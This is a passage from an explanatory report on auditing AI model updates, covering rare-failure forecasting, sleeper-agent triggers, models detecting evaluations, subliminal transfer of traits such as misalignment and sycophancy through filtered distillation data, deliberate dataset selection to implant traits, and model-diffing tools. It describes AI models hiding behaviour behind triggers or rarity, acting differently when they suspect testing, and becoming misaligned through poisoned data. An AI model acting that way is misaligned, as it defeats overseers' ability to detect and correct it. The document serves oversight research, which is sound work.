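where $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches, and $K$ and $s$ are the fitted constants. Suppose the one-in-100 prompt has a probability of 1 in $10^4$, and the one-in-1,000 prompt has 1 in $10^3$. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps falling by a quarter for every tenfold increase, it reaches 2.25 for the one-in-10,000 prompt and about 1.69 for the one-in-100,000 prompt. The worst prompt in a release of 100,000 should therefore produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, although nothing in the test came close to that.

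Jones and colleagues checked the method on Claude models by generating 100,000 prompts that asked how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a developer, and the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell-shaped distribution to all the scores.

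The overall risk can be high even when no single prompt is especially dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 63%.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the system prompt and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model would do on a real task.

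A tenfold error is large, but a forecast with that error can still distinguish a failure expected once a year from one expected every few hours. The method's assumptions are a bigger limitation. The test prompts have to come from the same distribution as the real ones, but attackers adapt. The researchers tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in scale, so extending them to billions of requests is an extrapolation. The method also requires reviewers to define the bad behaviour beforehand, which they can't do for an unknown update.

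The forecast has a more basic problem with deliberately conditional changes. It works by extrapolating from prompts that are similar to the dangerous ones but less dangerous, and that have a small but measurable probability of causing the misbehavior. If a model misbehaves only after one exact phrase, prompts without that phrase provide no evidence of the trigger, and the fitted curve describes only the model's accidental failures. The same is true when software intervenes on only some requests. These conclusions follow from the method's assumptions, and Jones and colleagues did not test it on planted triggers.

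### Triggers and suspicion of being tested

In the 2024 "sleeper agents" paper, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, and the models kept doing so after standard safety training. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant some triggers that no efficient test can find.

A model might also hide a behaviour by making it rare, without any trigger. If it acted badly at random once in a million requests, testers would almost certainly miss it. This is difficult for a model to do unaided. Anthropic repeated an evaluation by Serrano and colleagues (2026) in which a model must take a harmless action, such as naming a variable "foo", in 1% of its answers. Anthropic collected 4,000 answers in each of several settings, so a model that met the 1% target exactly would have taken the action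 about 40 times in each.

Mythos 5 and earlier Claude models took the action at a rate above zero but below 1% when the prompt contained a random identifier or told them to invent a random string and base the decision on it. When they had to find their own source of randomness, they never took the action. Even with the identifier, Mythos 5 sometimes decided that it should act and then reversed that decision. The finding is reassuring about models as of June 2026, but not about providers, because their software can pick one request in a million with an ordinary random number generator.

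A model that recognises tests could misbehave on only some requests without using random numbers, by behaving well whenever it suspected an evaluation. The rate of bad behaviour that reviewers measured would then be a poor estimate of the rate in real use. Sending more prompts of the same kind would not correct the estimate, because it would reduce only the random error.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined Mythos 5 before its release. When asked to tell real usage data from synthetic copies, the model was right 84% of the time, compared with 72% for Mythos Preview and 50% for guessing. In the same scenarios without that question, the model never mentioned that it might be in a test. The institute cautioned that a model may notice a test without mentioning it. In December 2026, the institute reported that, in almost every case, a newer Claude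 model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The obvious response is to make tests more realistic, and the institute had tried new methods of doing this for Mythos 5. These methods relied on the probabilities the model gave to certain tokens, which Anthropic supplied but ordinary customers cannot get. The institute credited the methods with most of the reduction in the model's stated suspicion that it was being tested, but they did little to stop the model from distinguishing real data from copies when asked.

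## Traits passed on through innocuous-looking training data

Reviewers inside a company can also look for problems before an update exists by reading its training data. Much of that data now comes from distillation, where a student model trains on a teacher's outputs. Developers often filter those outputs to remove anything they don't want the student to learn. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that filtering can fail. Students picked up traits from data in which neither people nor models could reliably find any sign of those traits.

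### The owl experiment

The main experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student:

1. The researchers told one copy of the model, in its system prompt, that it loved owls. This copy was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and it replied with more numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A program discarded every reply that broke a strict format, so no words got through. According to Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, this filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data.
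4. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, with no owl prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. This copy was the student.
5. They asked the student 50 questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word" and counted how often it chose owls.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. That control student also trained on number lists, so training on numbers alone does not explain the rise. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports a similar gain for owls, of 48 percentage points.

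A reviewer would need only about 16 answers from each version to detect a change this large, according to the sample-size formula for two-sample tests. But the reviewer would have to think to ask about animals, and nothing in the training data suggests doing so.

Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher, one prone to harmful answers. The student still became misaligned, even though they had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another version, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked harmless. The student again gave misaligned answers to open questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

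The researchers then tried to find the traits in the data by reading many examples, asking language models to classify the data, and putting examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait. None of these methods worked reliably.

Unlike steganography, this does not require anyone to intend a message. The researchers did not ask the teacher to hide anything, and no training objective rewarded it for doing so, whereas CycleGAN's did. A developer could pass on a trait this way by accident.

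### Why any data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher.

The simplest case is a model that computes a weighted sum. Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights by $\Delta$ from the shared starting point, where the student still is. On an input $x$, the teacher's output exceeds the student's by $\Delta\cdot x$. A training step that reduces this gap changes the student's weights by $\eta(\Delta\cdot x)\,x$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own movement is

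$$\Delta\cdot\big[\eta(\Delta\cdot x)\,x\big]=\eta(\Delta\cdot x)^2\ge 0$$

A square is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever $x$ is.

For example, suppose $\Delta = (2, 1)$, $x = (1, −1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The outputs differ by 1, and the student's weights change by (0.1, −0.1). The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the overall distance to the teacher still falls from 2.24 to 2.20. If $x$ were (1, −2), the two models would give the same output and the student's weights would not change.

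A neural network behaves much like a weighted sum when its weights change only slightly. Let the matrix $J_x$ record how much each output changes when each weight changes. The algebra in Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, then gives the same result for the student's movement $\Delta_S$ and the teacher's movement $\Delta_T$:

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert J_x\Delta_T\rVert^2\big]\ge 0$$

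If the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, $\Delta_T$ points in the direction that strengthens the trait, so a student that moves the same way acquires some of it too. The argument requires both models to start from the same weights, because otherwise the gap between their outputs reflects every difference between them, and the trait accounts for very little of it.

The theorem covers only one training step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests what happens over many steps in a small network with 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on random noise.

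The student then recognised 55% of handwritten digits, although it had never trained on any and guessing would score 10%. Its training steps pointed only very slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. Their average cosine with that direction was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, and the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the component of each step in that direction, the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

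The theorem also allows for no movement at all. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then trained a student to match only the teacher's outputs on handwritten digits. A small, simple network picked up about 41% of the confusion, but two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, picked up almost none.

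In the owl experiment, the trait came from a prompt and the teacher's weights were the same as the student's, so the theorem does not directly apply. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) gives an argument that covers this case. The owl prompt slightly changes the probability of each number the teacher writes, and the paper proves that, with unlimited data and under mild conditions, no other prompt fits the data as well. The student has no owl prompt, so training can improve the fit only by changing its weights to imitate the prompt's effect.

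Each answer may contain very little evidence of the prompt, but the evidence adds up. The update that made "Tuesday" slightly less likely had a divergence of about 0.0013 bits per answer. Over 10,000 answers, that comes to about 13 bits, enough to make one explanation of the data about 8,000 times as likely as the other.

### How numbers come to affect owls

These arguments show that the data contain a signal, but they don't explain how a language model acquires a fondness for owls from it. One early explanation is token entanglement, which *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) credits to Zur and colleagues. A model may have over 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary but computes all their scores from an internal list of only a few thousand values, so it cannot set every score independently. Raising the score of "owl" may also raise the score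 of some unrelated number. A student that learns to write this number more often would become more likely to say "owl".

Entanglement cannot fully explain the effect. Blank and colleagues recount that Schrodi and colleagues trained students only on tokens that were not entangled with the animal, and the effect persisted. Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to a small number of "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers.

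Blank and colleagues explain how the trait passes from teacher to student. They measured a model's average activations with and without the trait prompt. The difference between the two can serve as a steering vector for the trait. During training, the student's activations shifted in nearly the same direction as this vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it generated its numbers prevented almost all of the effect, and undoing the shift in a trained student removed over half of its preference.

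This also helps explain why preferences for only some animals transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector did not make the model prefer the animal, and students did not learn the preference from numbers either.

The steering-vector account is well supported for the two open models in those main experiments. It is also compatible with divergence tokens, which explain where the signal is in the data, not what the student does with it. Madl argues that no single explanation covers every case, because how a trait passes to the student depends on the trait and on how developers train the student.

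Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) take a more sceptical view in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Most of these experiments used LoRA fine-tuning. The effect was strongest when LoRA added an intermediate number of weights, and it vanished when the researchers trained all the model's weights instead. It also depended on the system prompt. One student chose wolves 50% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% with an empty one. The untrained model chose them 9% of the time.

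Transfer is fragile, but calling it an artifact goes too far. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer when they trained all of a small model's weights. Two Llama models learned almost nothing under the usual method, but when Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens to the system prompt in both training and testing, the same kind of data changed the models' preferences. A failed transfer therefore doesn't show that the data are clean, since training on them in another way might still pass on the trait.

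### Why the effect mostly needs a common base model

Number lists from GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (saved set of weights). *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version of the study published in Nature in April 2026, says the two models must have the same or "behaviourally matched" base models for traits to pass between them.

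The steering-vector account offers a reason why a student with a different base model doesn't pick up the trait. A direction in a model's activations that represents "owl" also affects which numbers the model writes, and this effect differs from model to model. Training a student with a different base to imitate those numbers therefore pushes its activations in a direction unrelated to owls.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues found that they are not, although transfer is much weaker without them. They worked with versions of Pythia, a family of open models, that differed in their starting weights or in the order of their original training data. A run counted as a success if the student chose the target animal more often than any control student did:

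| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median gain in those runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The medians exclude the unsuccessful runs, so the typical gain between different models was even smaller. Most of these models had only 160 million weights, and the strongest transfer between different models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability.

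Sharing a base model with the teacher no longer increased transfer when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its text. Those probabilities include the teacher's scores for animal names, even where the text mentions no animal. In related tests, excluding the names from training greatly reduced the transfer. A developer who distils from probabilities should therefore not rely on a different base model for protection.

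### Traits in ordinary prose

Few developers train models on number lists, but ordinary writing can carry traits too. Gisler and colleagues told an animal-loving GPT-4.1 nano to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals. They discarded paraphrases that contained words related to the animal or that a second model scored at 0.95 or less out of 1 for keeping the meaning. They then trained students on 10,000 of the rest.

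Compared with students of a neutral teacher, these students preferred dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often and eagles 11.1 points more often. The gains for elephants and wolves were under three points, and the gain for owls was not statistically significant.

The researchers also had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins, including one that called them "vicious bullies". The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Paraphrases of the same insults by a neutral teacher had no significant effect, so mentioning dolphins does not alone explain the rise. The study covered one model, and no human systematically checked the paraphrases, but it suggests that a developer cannot cancel a trait by adding text that contradicts it.

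Someone could also exploit the effect deliberately, without writing any new text, by choosing which examples to keep from an existing dataset. Hu and colleagues used a method called Logit-Linear Selection on a public collection of 740,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. For every pair, they measured how much an instruction to be extremely sycophantic raised a small model's preference for the answer marked as better. They kept 25,000 of the highest-scoring pairs and trained five models on them. All five became more sycophantic, including four unrelated to the model used for scoring. Pairs selected using an instruction to be evil made models more misaligned.

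### Toy traits and harmful ones

According to Nature Asia, the researchers themselves call traits such as favourite animals simplistic. A favourite animal is a single word, and little in a model's training works against changing it. Harmful traits might be harder to pass on, because safety training pushes a model away from harmful answers.

Several experiments show that traits can pass from teacher to student through training data that looks innocuous. Cloud and colleagues found that students became misaligned. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), students trained on number lists from a malicious teacher gave misaligned answers 29.55% of the time. Madl found that sycophancy passed to students at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, even after he removed words of agreement and correction from the training objective. *Subliminal Transfer of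 Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a smaller quirk, a bias towards one answer letter in multiple-choice questions, transferred in seven of eight models, by up to about ten points.

The objection is therefore wrong about harmful dispositions, but it partly holds for dangerous skills. The language models in these experiments could already write about owls and produce harmful answers, and training only made them more likely to do so. The student that learned to recognise digits did gain a new skill, but it was a tiny network trained on the teacher's exact outputs for 60,000 noise images. The text of a teacher's answers contains much less information about the teacher than those outputs do.

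### What a reviewer can do

The most direct precaution is to trace where the training data came from. The Nature paper concludes that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and data as well as behaviour. These records have to cover more than one generation of models, because a trait can persist through several. Vo and colleagues trained models to prefer owls, then ran three chains of ten steps, each step training a fresh copy of the base model on numbers generated by the previous model. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100% to 55.6% after the first step, but was still 21.1% after the tenth. They chose two of the three original teachers because those teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so the trait might fade sooner in a typical chain. Outside reviewers seldom have such records and depend on the developer for them.

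A reviewer who knows which model was the teacher can test it. In most of these experiments the teacher showed its trait openly, so a test for that trait would have revealed it. Such a test is less reassuring if the teacher behaves well only when a prompt looks like a test, a case that particularly concerns Cloud and colleagues. A teacher's behaviour also does not fully predict what it passes on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to have about equally strong preferences for bears, but the teachers passed the preference on to very different degrees, depending on where the statements about bears appeared in the teachers' training documents.

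Some newer methods look for the trait in the data. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, searches for a system prompt that makes the training data as probable as possible, then has the model put that prompt into words. It named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven established prompt-search methods never did. It also worked on data from which student models had learned nothing. But it requires access to the model's weights, its descriptions can include invented details, and a single prompt may describe only the most prominent trait in a mixed dataset.

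Madl asked which hidden traits an audit can catch, and at what stage, when a student learns from a teacher's probabilities:

| Kind of trait | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digit recognition in a small network | The direction of the student's first training step predicts transfer almost perfectly | A test of the student shows it |
| Preference for a particular name | No reliable check | A scan for tokens that have become unusually probable can find it |
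| Sycophancy | No reliable check | The audits he tried missed it |

In the second case, Madl had excluded the name from the training objective, but its average probability rose about 2,500-fold, to 0.40, because related tokens carried the preference. He could remove the preference by editing the weights that produce the name's score. He found no similar fix for sycophancy, which is the more worrying trait.

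Most defences require the reviewer to know the trait already. Liu and colleagues, for example, cut misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45% by penalising movement in the harmful direction during training, but they had to identify that direction first. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes STIFLE, a method that does not need this knowledge. It assumes that a teacher model's trait has about the same effect on all the data the model writes, whereas the skills involved vary from task to task.

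The developer has the teacher write several datasets, such as number lists, code and news summaries, and trains a separate student on each. Suppose three students' weights move by 1.05, 0.90 and 1.05 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of some skill. The skill dominates the average, at 6 to 1. STIFLE divides each average by its variance, which gives 200 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill. In matrix form, the estimated direction is

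$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ measures how the changes vary between students.

Egan and colleagues tested this method on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using animal preferences as the trait. Removing the estimated direction from a student's update eliminated the preference and barely reduced performance on the task. To find out what the direction meant, they changed the weights much further along it, and the model began naming the animal in reply to unrelated questions. The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so someone has to interpret the result. It could also miss a trait that appears only under certain conditions, because it assumes that the trait affects every dataset.

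Finally, reviewers can test the student, preferably with several system prompts. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, their tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, so a reviewer who tested only that setting would have passed them. But on every test prompt, the students' activations were shifted in the owl-loving teachers' direction.

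## Comparing two models from the inside

A reviewer with full access can compare an updated model's activations with those of the previous version to look for hidden shifts like the ones in the owl experiments.

A reviewer with both weight files can find out within minutes whether the weights changed, because a program can compare the files number by number. Working out what the change does is much harder, since billions of numbers may differ. Researchers call this problem model diffing, after the "diff" programs that show software developers which lines of code have changed.

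Simplifying the weight differences can help. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* splits each table of differences into separate patterns, ranks them by strength and keeps only the strongest. Behaviours that researchers had implanted were concentrated in those patterns. Most methods, however, compare the computations the two models perform on the same text.

### Averaging the difference in activations

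The simplest of these methods comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. It requires neither the training data nor a guess about the subject of the update:

1. The researchers run both versions on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, which have nothing to do with the update.
2. At each of the first five tokens, they record the activations halfway through the network and subtract the old version's from the new one's.
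3. They average these differences over all the texts.
4. They decode the average into words. One way is to give the model a prompt that consists of words repeated in pairs, insert the average where the next word would go, and record which words the model produces.
5. They add a multiple of the average to the new model's activations while it answers unrelated questions. This is steering, and it exaggerates whatever the update added.

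If $h_{i,j}$ stands for the activations at token $j$ of text $i$, the average over $N$ texts is

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{new}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{old}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Averaging over many texts shrinks the part of the difference that varies from text to text. Suppose an update shifts one of the numbers by 0.1 on every text, while the rest of the difference varies by about 1. In a single text, the variation hides the shift. Over 10,000 texts, the variation averages out to about 0.01, a tenth of the shift.

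Minder and colleagues tried the method on 33 test models, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Each had a quirk that researchers had trained into it on purpose:

| Test models | What training had done |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | Taught false facts, for example about baking cakes |
| 6 | Taught harmful advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance, which made the model misbehave more generally |
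| 6 | Taught a guessing game in which the model hides a secret word |
| 1 | Created a love of cats, using only number lists from a cat-loving teacher |

When researchers steered the cat model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about "cozy cat coffee".

To measure how useful the results were, the researchers gave them to an investigating agent, a copy of GPT-5 that had to work out what each model had learned. A second model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had found the general subject, and higher grades required details. For comparison, other agents could only send prompts to both versions and read the replies.

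| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no activation results | 39% | 1% |

The agent identified the model's love of cats without sending it any prompts, although cats appeared nowhere in the model's training data. The agents without activation results also did very well on the guessing-game models, because those models' responses openly mention the game.

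### Why the traces are so clear

Minder and colleagues warn that their test models were probably too easy. Every training example for the cake model is about cakes, so the model can reduce its training errors by representing "cake" whatever the text. Averaging reveals this kind of constant shift.

To test this explanation, the researchers took the part of the new model's activations that lay along the average difference between the two models and replaced it with the old model's values. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the constant shift was a form of overfitting. The third became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but no more so than when the researchers replaced activations along unrelated directions.

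The traces weakened when the fine-tuning data included unrelated text. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the false fact reduced them substantially, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Some models also learned the false facts less well from the mixture, which explains part of the weakening. The broad training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

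This matters for oversight because commercial updates resemble the mixture more than the cake model. A provider may train on thousands of kinds of task at once. The 91% is therefore good evidence that the method can find a narrow change, such as a quirk trained in separately, but it gives little evidence of how well the method would work on ordinary updates.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the two versions give to possible next tokens. With the recommended settings, the method runs both versions on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts. At each token, it lists the 100 words or word parts whose scores the update raised most, then counts which ones appear most often. A word's score can rise sharply while the word remains far too improbable for the model to write, so the method picks up changes that never appear in the model's text. On data that mixed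 relevant and unrelated documents, it found more relevant words than the activation method at every ratio tested, up to two unrelated documents for each relevant one.

They also tested it on a model with 70 billion weights that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI training rewards, and then to hide them. One belief was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate. In an earlier exercise with these beliefs, some teams of human auditors failed even after tens of hours. The word counts included terms related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, such as "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin".

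However, Kocher and colleagues already had a list of beliefs to match the words against. Without that list, an auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know where to look, but not that the model believes a particular Kotlin feature lowers the score. They also found a belief about colour words in Spanish answers only when they used Spanish or multilingual text, so an auditor who tried only English would have missed it.

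### Exaggerating an update

Logit-difference amplification makes an update's effects larger so that rare ones become visible. (A logit is a token's score before softmax.) Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the rule

$$z^{\text{amplified}}=z^{\text{new}}+\alpha\left(z^{\text{new}}-z^{\text{old}}\right)$$

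At each step, the software computes both versions' scores for every token, extends the change by a factor $\alpha$, and draws the next token from the result.

Suppose a model can begin its reply to a dangerous request with only two tokens, "Sorry" or "Sure". The old version says "Sure" once in 100,000 replies, which means that its score for "Sure" is 11.5 below its score for "Sorry". An update narrows the gap to 9.2. Each unit of $\alpha$ narrows it by another 2.3:

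| $\alpha$ | Gap between the scores | How often the reply is "Sure" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 (old version) | 11.5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0 (new version) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1 in 11 |

A reviewer of the new version would need to read about 30,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing "Sure" at least once. With $\alpha$ at 2, the reviewer would need to read about 300.

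In a full answer, small boosts to many tokens multiply, so a much smaller $\alpha$ can be enough. Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and then asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. One answer in 10,000 was harmful, and setting $\alpha$ to 0.3 raised the rate to one in 30.

Amplification can also give a developer early warning during training. In another of Goodfire's experiments, a model complied with a certain harmful request once in 100 attempts after a round of reinforcement learning. After 5% of that training, it had refused in all 50,000 attempts, but with amplification it complied once in 25. This took an $\alpha$ of 20, because the model had changed very little by then. If $\alpha$ is too large for the size of the change, the model's text becomes incoherent.

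The reviewer needs scores for the whole vocabulary from both versions at every step, but the logprobs that some providers return cover only the few most probable tokens. In practice, only developers and people studying models with public weights can use the method.

Also, nobody serves the amplified model to users. Goodfire stresses that the method can reveal a behaviour but cannot measure how common it is, because it deliberately makes the behaviour more common.

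In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) show how to estimate the true failure rate. They study fine-tuning that makes a failure rarer, so they push the scores back from the fine-tuned model, through the old version and beyond it. In their main example, developers have trained a model to write programs that compare secret codes without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. A sample of 2,000 answers from either version usually contains no failures, but 124 of 1,024 answers failed at 4.5 steps beyond the old version.

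The method then works backwards from the amplified rate. The token probabilities of the failed answers show how quickly those answers become less likely as the amplification is reduced. If $P^*$ is the failure rate at amplification $\alpha^*$ and $s$ is the slope of its logarithm, the estimated rate at any weaker amplification $\beta$ is

$$\hat P(\beta)=P^*e^{\,s(\beta-\alpha^*)}$$

Suppose 10% of answers fail at three steps beyond the old version, and the slope implies that each step back makes failures ten times rarer. The old version should then fail about once in 10,000 answers, and the fine-tuned version, one step further back, about once in 100,000.

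Of 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of the rate that Reichherzer and colleagues found by counting failures directly. With fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, about 1,000 checked answers were enough to estimate rates down to roughly 1 in 100,000. Measuring such low rates by direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of answers. The formula assumes that the slope stays about the same all the way back. The reviewer also has to define the failure in advance, so the method suits a known danger better than an unexplained update.

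### One dictionary for two models

An average difference blends everything an update did into one direction for each position. Crosscoders try to separate the parts.

They build on the sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into features. A feature is a direction in the activations that ideally corresponds to one concept, such as baking or apologies. The autoencoder trains a dictionary of many thousands of features so that a small number of them, added together, can rebuild the activations at any given token. A crosscoder trains one dictionary for two models at once. Each feature $i$ has one strength $f_i$ at a given token but two directions, $d_i^A$ in model A and $d_i^B$ in model B. Training minimises the error in rebuilding both models' activations, $x^A$ and $x^B$:

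$$\mathcal L=\Big\lVert x^A-\sum_i f_i d_i^A\Big\rVert^2+\Big\lVert x^B-\sum_i f_i d_i^B\Big\rVert^2$$

Only a limited number of features may be active at once. After training, researchers sort the features by the relative length of their two directions:

$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature. A value near 1 means only model A uses it, and a value near 0 means only model B does.

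The sorting can mislead, mainly because training favours shared features. Suppose there is room for one more feature. A shared one would reduce the error by 5 in each model, or 10 in total, while one that only the new model uses would reduce it by 8. Training would add the shared one, though the reviewer wants the other.

Crosscoders that limit the number of active features by penalising their total strength have another problem. The penalty shrinks features and can split one shared concept into two features that each seem to belong to only one model. Researchers now usually set a fixed number of active features instead. In Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers reported that the two models consistently had almost the same number of "exclusive" features, and that many of these were active in similar contexts. This is another warning sign, because it would be an odd coincidence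 if the features reflected what fine-tuning had added.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses the bias towards sharing by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. A feature reserved for model A has no direction in model B, so it cannot become shared. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives. The researchers accept the extra false positives because, in a safety audit, missing a feature is worse than checking an unnecessary one.

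Even this design may miss a narrow update, whose effect on the activations is small. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a term to the training objective that rewards the dictionary for rebuilding the difference between the two models:

$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\Big\lVert (x^{\text{new}}-x^{\text{old}})-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{non-shared}} f_i\,(d_i^{\text{new}}-d_i^{\text{old}})\Big\rVert^2$$

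Shared features make up a fifth of the dictionary. They do not count towards this sum, so they cannot account for the difference. The training text includes answers that the two versions wrote, because an update's effects are strongest in those answers.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten narrowly trained models with 1 to 9 billion weights, of the same kinds that Minder and colleagues had used. They steered each model with the three features that belonged most clearly to one version. They reliably found features that could bring out or suppress the trained behaviour, which other crosscoders failed to do. The method only matched the activation-difference method, and it had to be trained on about 200 million tokens, whereas Minder and colleagues averaged over 10,000 short texts. For one narrow change, the activation-difference method seems the better first choice because it needs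 much less data. A dictionary could be more useful for an update with many separate effects, but neither study tested that.

### Models with different designs

Providers also replace a model with one of an entirely different design. The activations of the two models then have no numbers in common to subtract, but a crosscoder can still compare them, because it gives each feature a separate direction in each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a small DeepSeek model. They then tested features by steering:

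| Feature | Model | When suppressed | When amplified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen and DeepSeek | The model discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre | The model makes strongly pro-government statements |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | No notable effect | The model asserts US superiority |
| Refusal over copyright | GPT-OSS | The model attempts song lyrics but soon invents them | The model refuses to share a sandwich recipe |

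The steering results are evidence for labels that would otherwise be guesses, though the evidence is stronger for some labels than for others. Amplifying a feature can show that it causes a behaviour, while suppressing it shows whether the model relies on it. The copyright feature passed both tests, but the American feature passed only the first, so it may play little part in what Llama ordinarily writes.

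Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that the Communist Party feature reappeared in all five repetitions of the search and the American feature in four. The Communist Party feature also appeared in the DeepSeek model, but that model is a version of Qwen3-8B, so this is weaker evidence than finding it in an unrelated model would be.

A single comparison can produce thousands of exclusive features, and somebody has to pick out the few that matter. The researchers had chosen the Llama and Qwen pair because of earlier findings about political censorship in a Chinese model, so they had some idea of what to look for. Anthropic suggests the tool might have caught the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but nobody has tried it on the versions before and after that update. When Anthropic published the suggestion, it had not yet used the tool on any frontier model.

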